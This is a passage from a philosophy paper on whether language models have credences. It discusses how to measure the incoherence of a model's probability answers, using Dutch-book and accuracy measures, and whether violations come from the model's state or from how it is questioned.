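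Incoherent credences are then no more mysterious than believing that a meeting is on Tuesday and that it is on the 14th, without noticing that the 14th is a Wednesday.

The explanation assumes that the ordinary notion of probability obeys the axioms. Lennertz (2025) notes in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?* that critics think this assumption needs its own argument, perhaps a Dutch book or accuracy argument. If so, the explanation makes no progress. It also requires that we can know without evidence that probabilities are additive, so a theorist who sincerely rejects additivity would have to be confused about the concept of probability. Lennertz, who is sympathetic to the view, admits that this may be implausible.

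His main concern is a different objection, based on a case of Konek's. Amy wonders whether her package has arrived. She knows that it has if and only if a certain prime number, one less than 2 to the power 82,589,933, ends in 1 or 3. She also knows that the number must end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Her evidence settles the matter, but she hasn't done the calculation. (Powers of 2 end in 2, 4, 8 and 6 in turn, so this prime ends in 1 and the package has arrived.) A credence of 0.5 seems sensible for Amy, but she doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5, since she knows that it is either 0 or 1.

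Buchanan and Dogramaci reply to cases like this by distinguishing Amy's credence, which is a belief about how likely the delivery is, from her unsettled beliefs about what probability certain evidence gives to it. Her credence concerns her evidence without being a belief *about* that evidence, just as a child can believe that it is noon without having any beliefs about time zones. Lennertz prefers a reply based on *acceptance*. You can accept Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land without believing that they are true. Similarly, Amy can accept that the probability is 0.5 while she decides whether to ask a neighbour to fetch the package.

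Lennertz leaves open whether an acceptance of this kind is a credence. People can reasonably accept different things for different purposes, so if acceptances are credences, someone could accept 0.7 for the bridge claim in one inquiry and 0.6 for its negation in another without making a mistake. Inconsistent beliefs would then no longer explain every case of incoherence. If acceptances are not credences, that explanation still holds, but Amy only acts as though she had a credence of 0.5, when most people would say that she really is undecided.

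### Irrational models and arational ones

According to Buchanan and Dogramaci, the ordinary way to express a credence is to say something like "there's a 70 per cent chance". If they are right, the belief view implies that researchers looking for a model's credence would do better to ask it for a probability than to measure the probability of the token "yes", provided that the model believes what it states.

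Hofweber and colleagues define credence using the probability of assent, but they too treat coherence as a norm. They say that assenting to not-p exactly as strongly as one dissents from p is "at best a norm of rationality", and they leave this requirement out of their definition of credence, along with the complement rule. If the definition included the complement rule, a researcher could not discover from a model's credences that it handles negation badly.

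A system can violate a norm only if the norm applies to it. Hofweber and colleagues therefore distinguish *arational* systems, such as toasters, from *irrational* ones, which break norms that do apply to them. They ask whether a language model has states such as beliefs, whether coherence norms apply to those states, and whether the model meets those norms. The numbers 0.7 and 0.6 are most relevant to the third question. A person, a faulty printed list and a model could all produce these numbers, but only the person would clearly be irrational.

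We therefore can't infer that a model is arational because it is incoherent, or that it is rational because it is coherent. A model trained only to predict text would be arational on their account even if its text happened to be consistent enough that all its numbers satisfied the probability axioms.

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether rationality applies to internal states that represent the world. Some engineers call any system rational if it does what it is supposed to do, which would include a working toaster, but the paper sets this sense aside because it ignores how the system succeeds. Getting true answers from something doesn't prove that it has internal states that represent the world, let alone beliefs. For example, we can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about them. Hofweber and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that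 a model's internal states represent the world, and their conclusion that coherence norms apply to some models depends on this.

Where the norms do apply, they apply however the model came to be in its present state. If developers edit a single fact in a model, the model hasn't reasoned its way to the change, but its beliefs should still fit together afterwards. If its training aimed at truth, it can be criticized for now placing someone at a different university while keeping an occupation that no longer fits. Hofweber and colleagues don't extend this to norms for *revising* credences in light of evidence, because they think it is unclear what evidence would be for a present-day language model.

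### Whether models have credences at all

The normative claim defeats the argument that a model's numbers can't be credences because they are incoherent, but it gives no reason to think that they are credences. Keeling and Street conclude that it is at least plausible that language models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

They take the question to be about psychologically real states of the same kind that people have, which help to cause behaviour. A state that merely resembled a credence in some respects wouldn't count. If a state is a credence because of the job it does, and a computational state can do that job, then both neurons and computer chips can realise credences. These assumptions are disputed in the philosophy of mind, but one can make them about credences without supposing that a model has feelings or experiences.

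Keeling and Street put little weight on models' statements of confidence, the most obvious evidence for credences. A model learns to imitate human text, which is full of expressions of confidence, so it would probably produce them whether or not it had any confidence to express. Credences are also one possible explanation among others for what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated environment.

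Evidence from inside the models is more promising. Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true, so a model's internal states contain some information about truth. Keeling and Street give two reasons why this doesn't show that models have credences. The information might belong to some other attitude, since a system whose desires happened to be stronger for true propositions would allow the same predictions. And even a state that works like a belief might be all or nothing, whereas a credence needs a quantity that represents how confident the system is in the proposition.

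If language models had no credences, every attribution of a credence to a model would be false. It would be wrong to say that a model is 70 per cent confident that a bridge opened before 1900, and equally wrong to say that it should change its mind because it is also 60 per cent confident that the bridge did not.

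## How much incoherence a set of credences can contain

The weaker versions of premise 1 require numbers to be coherent *enough* to be credences. Some such limit is plausible, because if someone's numbers for related claims had nothing to do with one another, we would hesitate to call them opinions. To apply such a limit to a language model, we have to measure its incoherence and justify where we draw the line.

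### Measuring incoherence

De Finetti only separated coherent probabilities from incoherent ones. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) measure degrees of incoherence by the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee, divided by the size of the bets. That size can be either the total stake or the largest single stake. For example, an agent who gives 0.6 to both a claim and its complement, and buys a ticket on each at a price of 0.60 for a payout of 1, loses 0.20 whichever is true. The loss is 0.1 per unit of total stake and 0.2 per unit of the largest stake.

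Andrews and Sarkar use the loss per unit of total stake, which depends only on the largest change that any one number needs. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) prefer the loss per unit of the largest stake, which is also a distance to the nearest coherent set but adds up the changes to all the numbers. The bridge numbers therefore score 0.15 on the first measure and 0.30 on the second.

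The accuracy argument gives another measure, the largest improvement in Brier score that switching to a different set of credences would guarantee. All these measures count the bridge pair as worse than giving 0.6 to "rain and wind" and 0.5 to "rain", but they don't always agree. Suppose we ask two models about one claim for each of twenty unrelated bridges, and about each claim's negation. One model is coherent on nineteen bridges and gives 0.7 and 0.6 on the last. The other gives 0.56 and 0.46 for every bridge, like the near-miss model.

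| Case | Loss per unit of total stake | Loss per unit of largest stake | Guaranteed Brier improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge pair, 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Conjunction error, 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| One bad pair in twenty | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| Twenty near misses | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.004 |

The model with twenty near misses is more incoherent than the other model if we divide by the largest stake, but much less incoherent by the other measures. If we divide by the total stake, the bookmaker does best to bet only on the worst pair, so the other nineteen don't affect the score. For example, when Andrews and Sarkar pooled their questions about two companies without adding any that linked the companies, the combined score was the larger of the two separate scores.

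De Bona and Staffel prefer the largest stake because, with the total stake, someone who gives a credence of 0 to a single logical truth gets the worst possible score, whatever their other credences are. Their preference seems right if we want to judge a whole set of numbers. If we want to know whether a model has a credence about one particular bridge, its small errors about other bridges matter less.

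Schervish and colleagues also consider dividing the guaranteed loss by the most that one party could lose, which gives odd results for logical truths. An agent with credence 0.99 in a logical truth will sell for 0.99 a ticket that is certain to pay 1. Its guaranteed loss of 0.01 is also the most it could lose, so its score is 1, the same as if its credence in the logical truth were 0.

### Why the score depends on the questions

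If we ask a model only whether the bridge opened before 1900 and it answers 0.7, that answer is coherent. If we also ask about the negation and it answers 0.6, its incoherence score, measured by the largest stake, rises to 0.30. De Bona and Staffel point out that adding a credence can never lower this score, and the same is true of Andrews and Sarkar's measure, so asking a model more questions can't make it look more coherent.

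Dividing by the number of answers creates the opposite problem. The bridge pair scores 0.15 per answer, but adding coherent pairs of answers about nine other bridges lowers the score to 0.015. A tester could make almost any model pass by adding easy questions. A threshold such as 0.1 therefore means little until someone fixes the list of questions, and nothing about the model determines what should be on that list.

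### What an agent gains by becoming less incoherent

One reason the amount of incoherence matters is that an agent can benefit from reducing it without eliminating it. De Bona and Staffel have shown that an agent that moves its credences in a straight line towards the nearest coherent set becomes more accurate in every possible case and loses less to a bookmaker, even if it stops partway.

In the bridge example, moving halfway from credences of 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.55 and 0.45 gives 0.625 and 0.525. The Brier score falls from 0.45 to about 0.416 if the claim is true and from 0.65 to about 0.616 if it is false, while the guaranteed loss from buying a ticket on each falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The squared penalty is *convex*, meaning that the penalty for a number between two others is never more than the corresponding weighted average of their penalties. Since the end of the line has a better Brier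 score than the start whether the claim is true or false, every point in between does too.

The result requires a suitable measure of accuracy and applies only to this route. Credences of 0.1 in a claim and 0.85 in its negation are less incoherent than credences of 0.7 and 0.6, but if the claim is true, their Brier score is worse, at about 1.53 compared with 0.45. So the result doesn't imply that the more coherent of two models is more accurate.

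Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts that the size of a guaranteed loss measures a defect, but denies that it measures how well credences guide action. Conspiracy theorists and excellent forecasters can both be coherent, and so equally safe from a Dutch book. In his main example, a variant of the trick coin, someone knows that the chance of heads is 0.2 but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. The nearest coherent pair by the Brier score is 0.5 and 0.5.

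Suppose this person can choose between an option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails and one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. Given the known 0.2 chance of heads, their expected values are 3.8 and 4.6. Someone who acts on a credence of 0.2 in heads takes the better option, but anyone whose credence in heads is above one-third takes the worse one. Changing the credences in heads and tails to 0.5 and 0.5 or to 0.2 and 0.8 would remove the Dutch book, but only the first change would lead the person to take the worse option.

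Konek's remedy is to measure practical value by the choices that credences lead to, which strictly proper scoring rules can also do. If the rule for practical value is similar enough to the rule for accuracy, some route towards coherence guarantees improvement in both. De Bona and Staffel also allow exceptions. They recommend the smallest adjustment to agents who don't know where their incoherence comes from, but say that an agent who discovers the mistake should correct it.

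De Bona and Staffel also show that incoherent credences can support some conclusions better than others, unlike a contradiction in classical logic, from which everything follows. Take someone with credences of 0.4 in rain with wind, 0.4 in rain without wind, 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain. The first two should add up to the third, so a bookmaker can guarantee a profit of 0.10 with no stake above 1. The guaranteed loss stays at 0.10 if this person plans to have a credence of 0.5 in wind on learning that it is raining, but rises to 0.23 if they plan on 0.3. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 adds nothing to the loss, and for every incoherent set of starting credences there is at least one plan that adds nothing.

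Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, objects that ordinary Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more or less incoherent depending on what it observes. For instance, if the person in the last example also has credences of 0.05 in wind without rain and 0.05 in neither, the result depends on whether it rains. On learning that it is raining, they divide 0.4 by 0.9 and get 0.44 for wind and 0.44 for no wind, which sum to only 0.89. On learning that it is dry, they get 0.5 and 0.5, which are coherent. If a small difference in incoherence determined whether someone had credences, then whether they had them could depend on what they observed. De Bona and Staffel's plans avoid this problem, but an agent that doesn't follow them would still be subject to luck.

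### What meaningless numbers would score

A gap of 0.1 between a sum and 1 is hard to judge without knowing how large the gap would be if the numbers were unrelated. Suppose a program picks one number for a claim and another for its negation, independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Subtracting the second number from 1 gives another random number of the same kind, so the average gap is the average distance between two random points on a line of length 1, which is 1/3. A program that always prints 0.5 has a gap of 0. Qwen3.8-27B's average gap for first-token probabilities is 0.293, which is not much better than the random program's.

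These baselines are too crude to use alone, because the gap also depends on how extreme a model's numbers are. A model that gives every claim a random number between 0.45 and 0.55, with no connection between a claim and its negation, has an average gap of 0.033. Suppose a second model gives every claim either 0.95 or 0.05 and usually gives the negation the other number, but gives both the same number in one pair out of ten. Its average gap is 0.09, nearly three times as large, even though its answers about a claim and its negation are closely connected.

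A fairer comparison pairs the model's answer about one item with its answer about the negation of a *different* item. This shuffling keeps the range of numbers the model uses and any general tendency to say "yes", and breaks only the connection between a claim and its own negation. The cautious model's average gap is still 0.033 after shuffling, so its apparent coherence does not depend on that connection. If the bold model uses 0.95 and 0.05 equally often, its gap rises from 0.09 to 0.45. The shuffling should stay within one kind of question, so that an answer about "entailment" is paired with another item's answer about "not entailment".

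Li and colleagues deal with a similar problem by matching. On the 253 pairs where Jev's probability for the claim was within 0.1 of the one from Qwen's first-token readout, Jev's average gap was 0.028 and Qwen's was 0.257, so Jev's advantage doesn't come merely from being more confident about the claims.

Shuffling can fail to reveal a connection when most of the error is the same on every item. Qwen's answers about "entailment" and its negation sum to 0.472 less than 1 on average. Shuffling doesn't change this average shortfall, and the average gap between the sums and 1 can't be smaller than the shortfall, so the gap for shuffled pairs would also be at least 0.472. The actual gap is 0.477, and it would be much the same whether or not the two answers were connected. To test for a connection, we would have to remove the common error and see whether the remaining differences still match up.

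### Violations that a change of scale removes

Some common errors might come from the scale we use to read the numbers. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda raised this possibility for credences defined by an agent's choices. If an agent maximises expected utility with a probability function p, we could instead describe the agent with the numbers 9p + 1, which run from 1 to 10 and break the probability axioms, as long as we also change the rule that combines these numbers with utilities. Both descriptions fit every choice the agent makes.

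Now suppose that a model's numbers for a claim and its negation, s and n, always satisfy

s² + n² = 1.

A model might give 0.8 and 0.6 to one claim and its negation, and about 0.95 and 0.32 to another claim and its negation. These pairs sum to 1.4 and about 1.3, so by the usual measures the model is very incoherent. But the squares of the numbers in each pair sum to 1, with 0.64 and 0.36 for the first and about 0.9 and 0.1 for the second. If the squares also satisfy the other rules of probability, we have good reason to say that the model's state is coherent and that we were reading it on the wrong scale.

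Rescaling a single pair so that it sums to 1 is too easy to mean much. For example, raising 0.7 and 0.6 to the power of about 1.62 turns them into 0.56 and 0.44. The test becomes informative when one rescaling has to work for many pairs. Suppose a model gives 0.8 and 0.6 on one item and 0.8 and 0.3 on another. A rescaling that made both pairs sum to 1 would have to turn 0.6 and 0.3 into the same number, because both are paired with 0.8, and this would erase a difference in confidence. In general, if the pairs scatter around a curve instead of lying on it, no rescaling that keeps higher numbers higher can remove the scatter.

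Conjunction errors also survive any rescaling that preserves order. If "rain and wind" gets a higher number than "rain", it still does after the rescaling. So a conjunction error of 0.1 may be better evidence of a faulty state than a complement error of 0.3, even though it is smaller on every measure in the table.

Subtracting a bias shared by all items, such as an extra 0.15 on every number, removes it, but may not remove errors that push one item's sum up and another's down. Most of Jev's complement error looks shared, since its average gap is only slightly larger than its average excess, and the excess is concentrated where Jev is least sure of the label. This pattern could arise if the pairs lie near a single curve that bulges in the middle, in which case one rescaling would remove most of the error.

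But a single scale can't correct everything that Li and colleagues found. Jev gave "either Y or Z" 0.05 less on average than "not X", although the two are equivalent when exactly one of the three labels applies. A separate correction for each form of question is unlikely to suit both subjects, because compared with what coherence requires on average, Jev overrated "not X" by 0.029 on the sentence pairs and underrated it by 0.029 on the biomedical questions. Potash's persistent residuals, which vary in direction from item to item, also suggest that a shared bias is only part of the problem.

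Anyone who proposes a rescaling should choose it on some items and test it on others, because a flexible enough curve can fit almost any short list of pairs. Rescaling is also more plausible for token probabilities than for percentages a model states. The probability of the token "yes" may not be on the same scale as confidence, but "80 per cent" already has a meaning in English, and readers who rely on it will not rescale it first.

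### Is there a threshold?

The best candidate for a principled cut-off is a shuffling test, which compares a model's answers about a claim and its negation with pairs of answers about unrelated items. If the matched answers fit together no better than the unrelated ones, even after correcting for a shared bias, there is no evidence that the model connects a claim with its negation. This is a very low bar, because a model can pass by handling negation correctly on a small share of the questions. A model that fails may still connect claims in other ways.

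A higher threshold could be based on how well credences guide choices. In the earlier choice between a sure gain and a gamble, credences of 0.7 and 0.6 left the ranking unsettled for a much wider range of prizes than credences of 0.56 and 0.46 did. This explains why greater incoherence makes credences less useful, but the range widens gradually as the sum of the two credences moves away from 1, so no particular sum marks the point where they stop guiding choices.

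We could also require a model to be about as coherent as people are. The argument would then no longer disqualify everyone, but people's coherence varies a lot with the task, as the different versions of the Linda problem show. It also seems arbitrary to make whether a model has credences depend on how well people reason.

A defender of premise 1 can reply that a requirement need not be precise. Some men are clearly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. The reply is reasonable, but it limits the argument to clear cases. A random number generator is clearly too incoherent to have credences, while GPT-6.1 Sol surely is not. For systems between them, the verdict could depend on whether we measure incoherence by dividing the loss by the total stake or by the largest stake.

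Baldness varies mainly along one dimension, whereas a model's coherence varies with the rule being tested, the subject and how the question is asked. It therefore seems better to treat being credence-like as a matter of degree, as Herrmann and Levinstein do for beliefs, and to judge it separately for each subject. On this approach, Claude Haiku 5.5's numbers were much more credence-like when it had to work out which single fault a pump had than when it followed chains of claims about invented companies.

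## Whether the incoherence lies in the model's state or in the questioning

A model's answers show how incoherent its credences are only if the answers express those credences. When a model assigns 0.7 to the bridge claim and 0.6 to its negation, it may have coherent credences and report them badly. It may also switch between several coherent views, treat two descriptions of the same thing as if they described different things, or have no settled view and generate each number when asked. These explanations lead to different predictions, but the predictions overlap, which makes the explanations harder to tell apart.

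### A coherent state and a biased report

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) give a detailed account of how people with coherent underlying credences could state incoherent ones. They suppose that people judge a probability by remembering or imagining cases and counting them. Someone who wonders whether they can knock a coconut off its stand might picture a few throws. If they picture only one and it succeeds, the frequency of success is 1, an absurdly confident estimate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people correct for this by adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the count. With b = 1, one success in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3.

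If a person's underlying credence is p and they draw N independent cases, their average report is

(Np + b) / (N + 2b).

The correction moves reports towards 0.5, and moves them further when N is small. It usually makes a single judgement more accurate but makes sets of judgements incoherent.

Checking whether "A and B" holds in each case takes more effort than checking A, so people may look at fewer cases for a conjunction. Suppose b = 1 and someone has a credence of 0.10 in A, which they judge from 10 cases. Their average report is (1 + 1) / 12, or about 0.17. If their credence in "A and B" is 0.08 and they judge it from 5 cases, their average report is (0.4 + 1) / 7 = 0.20. They commit the conjunction fallacy on average, although their underlying credences are coherent. If both samples were the same size, they would not commit it on average, because the formula would give a higher report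 for the higher p.

The complement rule survives the correction. If the person draws N cases for a claim and N for its negation, the average reports sum to

(Np + b + N(1 − p) + b) / (N + 2b) = 1.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed a rival account without any correction. On their view, people misread each remembered case with probability d, so the average report is (1 − 2d)p + d. If d equals b / (N + 2b), this is the same formula, so we can't tell from average reports of this kind whether someone is hedging sensibly or misremembering. The accounts differ about conditional probabilities. When Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about closely related kinds of weather, such as icy and frosty, their model best fitted the average answers of 40 students, and the rival best fitted those of 18. The students' individual answers favoured neither account as clearly.

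Zhu and Griffiths extend the sampler to language models, but grant that the models' answers don't qualitatively distinguish it from its rival. They argue that predicting the next word well can amount to implicitly inferring what lies behind the text, including how probable an event is. However, they assume in their derivation that the model reports this probability truthfully, which is in doubt here.

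### Testing the sampler against models' biases

Exactly one of three labels applies to each of Li and colleagues' items, so a coherent state's credences must average 1/3 for the labels and 2/3 for their negations. We can therefore compare a model's average answers with these averages and with what the sampler would produce from them.

| Question | Any coherent state | Sampler, N = 5 and b = 1 | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token | Qwen3.8-27B, stated |
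|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label X? | 0.333 | 0.381 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| Is the label not X? | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| Is the label Y or Z? | 0.667 | 0.619 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

A sample of five, chosen to match Jev's average for single labels, also comes within 0.005 of its average for "Y or Z". But the sampler gives the same figure for "not X" as for "Y or Z", and Jev's average for "not X" is clearly higher. The complement rule requires the answers for X and "not X" to sum to 1. The sampler predicts that they will on average, but Jev's average sum is 1.054.

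Jev's individual answers fit even worse. Five cases and b = 1 allow only six reports, from 1/7 (about 0.14) to 6/7 (about 0.86), but Jev gives some answers below 0.1 and some above 0.9. If the pull stayed the same, a larger sample with a heavier correction would allow more values in between, but the average report for any claim would still lie between 0.14 and 0.86.

Neither readout of Qwen fits the sampler, which should raise the average for single labels and lower it for negations by the same amount. The first-token readout is too low for both, and the stated probabilities are too high for negations.

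One could rescue the sampler by supposing that a model draws fewer cases for a negation, as people may do for a conjunction. Write k for N / (N + 2b) when the question is plain and k′ for the same fraction when it contains "not". The average reports then sum to

1 + (k − k′)(p − ½).

Since p averages 1/3 over the three labels, the average sum is 1 − (k − k′)/6. Both k and k′ lie between 0 and 1, so the shortfall can't exceed 1/6, or about 0.17, but Qwen's first-token shortfall is 0.264. For sums above 1, as with Jev and Qwen's stated probabilities, the model would have to draw more cases for the negated question than for the original, which is the opposite of the expected difference.

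The two Qwen readouts are good evidence that some of the fault lies in the questioning. They come from the same weights and nearly the same prompts, yet their average sums are 0.736 and 1.054. Because these sums are 0.318 apart, at least one differs from the average sum of the model's credences by 0.159 or more, even if the credences themselves are incoherent.

A lean towards "yes" describes Jev's excess better than a pull towards 0.5. If we add 0.26 to the log-odds of every "yes", a pair at 0.5 and 0.5 becomes 0.565 and 0.565, which sum to 1.13. A pair at 0.95 and 0.05 becomes about 0.96 and 0.06, which sum to only 1.02. Jev's average excess also falls, from 0.13 where it is least confident of the label to 0.01 where it is most confident. But the same lean should raise Jev's answers about "Y or Z", and those are too low. A constant lean towards "no" also fails to explain Qwen's first-token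 readout, because it would produce violations of the same size everywhere on the log-odds scale, whereas the actual violations are largest on the pairs where Qwen is most confident.

Stated probabilities may also depend on which numerals are common in text. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write 30 more often. Qwen's 960 stated probabilities take only eight values, and expressing a coherent state in so few values could leave some pairs far from coherent.

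### A pull towards 0.5 and the law of total probability

A fixed offset can't explain why Potash's persistent residuals are positive for some items and negative for others, but a pull towards 0.5 can produce both. In the textile plant example, a model could have exactly the right credences but report them with N = 6 and b = 1.

| Claim | Credence | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| The Gazette is careful | 0.258 | 0.319 |
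| The Gazette is careless | 0.742 | 0.682 |
| The plant will close, if the Gazette is careful | 0.114 | 0.211 |
| The plant will close, if the Gazette is careless | 0.374 | 0.406 |
| The plant will close | 0.307 | 0.355 |

The first four reports imply 0.343 for closure, not 0.355, which is a residual of about 0.05. Rewording the question won't remove it. Let z be the credence that the source is careful, x₁ and x₀ the credences in closure if it is careful and if it is careless, and k again the fraction N / (N + 2b). With average reports, the direct answer exceeds the implied one by

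k(1 − k)(z − ½)(x₁ − x₀).

The last two factors can each be positive or negative, so the sampler predicts that the direction of the residual depends on the item. Potash's results show this pattern, which a fixed offset can't predict.

The pull should also make different models err in the same direction on the same item if their underlying credences are roughly right, since k(1 − k) is never negative. Potash's models don't do this reliably. On the items about invented companies and people that described the sources only in words, DeepSeek V4-Pro's direct answers averaged 0.19 too high in log-odds relative to its other answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's averaged 0.32 too low. The models may have had quite different underlying credences on these vague items, but then the pull alone doesn't explain the pattern.

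### Several coherent fragments

In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), David Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He attributed this inconsistency to his beliefs being divided into fragments, each consistent, which came into play in different situations. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed the idea by describing which information a person can use for each task. For example, someone may agree at once that "dreamt" ends in "mt" but be unable to name an English word with that ending.

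A model could be fragmented in this way about the bridge, with one fragment giving the claim 0.7 and its negation 0.3, and another giving them 0.4 and 0.6. If the plain question activates the first fragment and the negated question activates the second, the answers are 0.7 and 0.6. Each fragment is coherent, so the model would have credences even on the strictest version of premise 1, though only relative to a prompt.

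To test this, we could keep whatever activates the fragment fixed and change only the question. If a certain opening sentence reliably activates one fragment, the model's answers about an event and its complement should be 0.7 and 0.3, or 0.4 and 0.6, but not 0.7 and 0.6. Andrews and Sarkar came close to this test when they added the same irrelevant remark to both questions. If the remark had merely selected a coherent fragment, GPT-OSS-120B's answers should have become more coherent, but they became less coherent.

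Li and colleagues also sent Jev all ten questions about an item in a single request, in shuffled order. Its average violation of the complement rule stayed at 0.064, and its answers changed no more than when the researchers repeated a question. This is evidence against the idea that separate requests activate separate fragments, but it is weaker than it seems because Jev may process each question on its own even when they arrive together. TypeSafe has not published Jev's design.

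The fragmentation hypothesis becomes empty if we posit a new fragment for every prompt, since any set of answers would then fit. It is worth taking seriously only if a few fragments account for many answers.

### One claim under two descriptions

A person can have different credences in what is, in one sense, a single claim. Chalmers, in *Probability and Propositions*, discusses Wanda Tinasky, the pseudonym of someone who wrote letters to Californian newspapers in the 1980s. In Chalmers's simplified version, a professor of English at first thinks it equally likely that Tinasky was the novelist Thomas Pynchon or an obscure poet called Tom Hawkins. After comparing their writings, he is 99 per cent sure that it was Hawkins. Suppose that a claim is identified by the people it is about and what is said about them. Then, if Tinasky was Hawkins, "Tinasky is Hawkins" is the same claim as "Hawkins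 is Hawkins", which the professor was certain of all along.

This is the philosopher Gottlob Frege's puzzle about names, applied to credences. Chalmers concludes that the objects of credence must be finer than the view allows. He also gives a case about updating. Utterson has a credence of 0.1 that Dr Jekyll has schizophrenia, and 0.9 on the supposition that Jekyll has a certain property. He then sees that Mr Hyde has the property. Jekyll is Hyde, but Utterson doesn't know this, so he would be mistaken to raise his credence to 0.9.

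The same reasoning can excuse a model. If it doesn't connect the Forth Bridge with the railway bridge in Hitchcock's film *The 39 Steps*, it can give 0.9 to the Forth Bridge having opened before 1900 and 0.4 to the bridge in the film having done so, without being incoherent. But this won't excuse much of the sensitivity to wording that Potash measured, because his three wordings describe the event in the same way and differ only in how they ask for the number.

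It also doesn't excuse assigning 0.7 to a sentence and 0.6 to its explicit negation. "The bridge opened before 1900" and "The bridge did not open before 1900" use the same words for the bridge and mention the same date. On both Chalmers's view and the one he rejects, the second is the negation of the first. If every prompt presented the bridge in its own way, so that no two prompts concerned the same claim, then no answers could conflict, and we could not use them to predict what the model would say next.

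Chalmers considers a reply his opponents could make, that probability theory describes ideal reasoners and the professor isn't one. A rational person may give 0.5 to a logical truth that is too complicated to check, and perhaps ignorance about Tinasky is a similar limitation. Someone might excuse the model in the same way. The excuse is better when the logical connection is harder to work out. Jev had to use the stated rule that exactly one label applies to see that "not X" and "Y or Z" are equivalent, which is a short step. A model only needs to understand "not" to see that a sentence and its negation can't both be true.

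### Numbers made up on the spot

Someone who has never heard of a bridge may, if pressed, make up a probability that it opened before 1900. If a model always does this, it has no credences, so its answers can't be misreporting them.

An answer calculated when the question is asked is not necessarily made up. A network calculates every answer afresh, but people also work out answers they had not stored, such as the product of 17 and 24. The distinction depends on whether the calculations for related questions rely on a common estimate, such as an estimate of the bridge's age. Repeating a question can't show whether they do. The same prompt starts the same calculation, so a model could give the same number every time even if its other answers don't rely on the same estimate.

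If no common estimate underlies a model's answers about a claim and its negation, those answers should match no better than the shuffled answers described in the last section, after allowing for any general lean. The answers to plain questions, at least, reflect the material. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the label that Qwen's first-token readout rated highest matched the reference label for 56 per cent of items, and Jev's top-rated label matched it for 64 per cent. Guessing would match 33 per cent. The two systems' probabilities for the labels had a rank correlation of 0.87.

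The sizes of the two systems' complement violations were only weakly correlated across items (rank correlation 0.18). If some items were confusing in themselves, both systems should have gone wrong on the same ones. It seems more likely that each assesses the text fairly well and then handles certain forms of question badly in its own way. But this doesn't establish that each system uses the same assessment to answer the plain and negated questions. Qwen's low first-token averages for both "entailment" and its negation could come from a real judgement about the label and a much cruder response to the negated question.

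### What averaging, rewording and joint questions can separate

| Explanation | Average repeats of one prompt | Average over many wordings | Ask related questions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent state, random noise | Violation disappears | Violation disappears | Little change, unless the answers share a sample |
| Coherent state, fixed bias | Violation remains | Remains if every wording has the bias | Remains if the bias does |
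| Coherent fragments | Violation remains | Disappears if every question activates the same mix | Disappears if one fragment answers them all |
| Two descriptions of one thing | Violation remains | Remains if the descriptions stay the same | Disappears if the model notices the identity |
| No common estimate | Only the random part disappears | No reason to disappear | Can disappear, because later answers can follow earlier ones |

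Repeating a prompt is a good way to identify random noise, which explains only a small part of Jev's violations. Noise explains even less of the violations in Qwen's first-token readout. Li and colleagues repeated that readout on 20 items, where noise would account for an average violation of 0.006, compared with the 0.293 observed.

Rewording is harder to interpret because a violation that disappears when we average over wordings may come from one coherent state with unstable reports or from several coherent fragments. In the bridge example, the fragments average to 0.55 and 0.45, which are coherent, as is any weighted average of coherent sets of probabilities. Claude Opus 5.5's estimated persistent residual of zero is therefore compatible with either explanation. A violation that survives rewording doesn't prove that the state is incoherent, since all the wordings may share a bias.

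Joint questions are least informative when a model does well on them. GPT-OSS-120B's near-perfect answers to 14 questions asked at once could come from a single fragment, or from a model with no prior opinion that wrote down one number and chose the others to fit it.

New evidence might separate some of these cases. Suppose we tell the model, in separate sessions, that the bridge is made of prestressed concrete, which makes an early date less likely. If its answer about the claim falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and its answer about the negation rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the sum is still 1.3, but the answers have shifted by equal and opposite amounts, as they would if both came from one estimate with a fixed lean. If the answer about the negation stays at 0.6, it probably doesn't depend on the same estimate. Two fragments could each respond sensibly to the new evidence, so we would need to run this test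 alongside the one with a fixed opening sentence.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to bypass the model's answers by using probes, which take its internal activations as input rather than the sentence itself. If a probe's numbers for the bridge claim and its negation summed to 1 while the model's answers summed to 1.3, we would have some reason to attribute the incoherence to the steps between the internal state and the answer.

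To meet Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion, a probe must do more than satisfy the complement rule. The representation must also be *rich*, meaning that the same method of measurement works on logical combinations. If a probe applies to "Paris is in France" and to "Proust was a French author", it should also apply to their conjunction.

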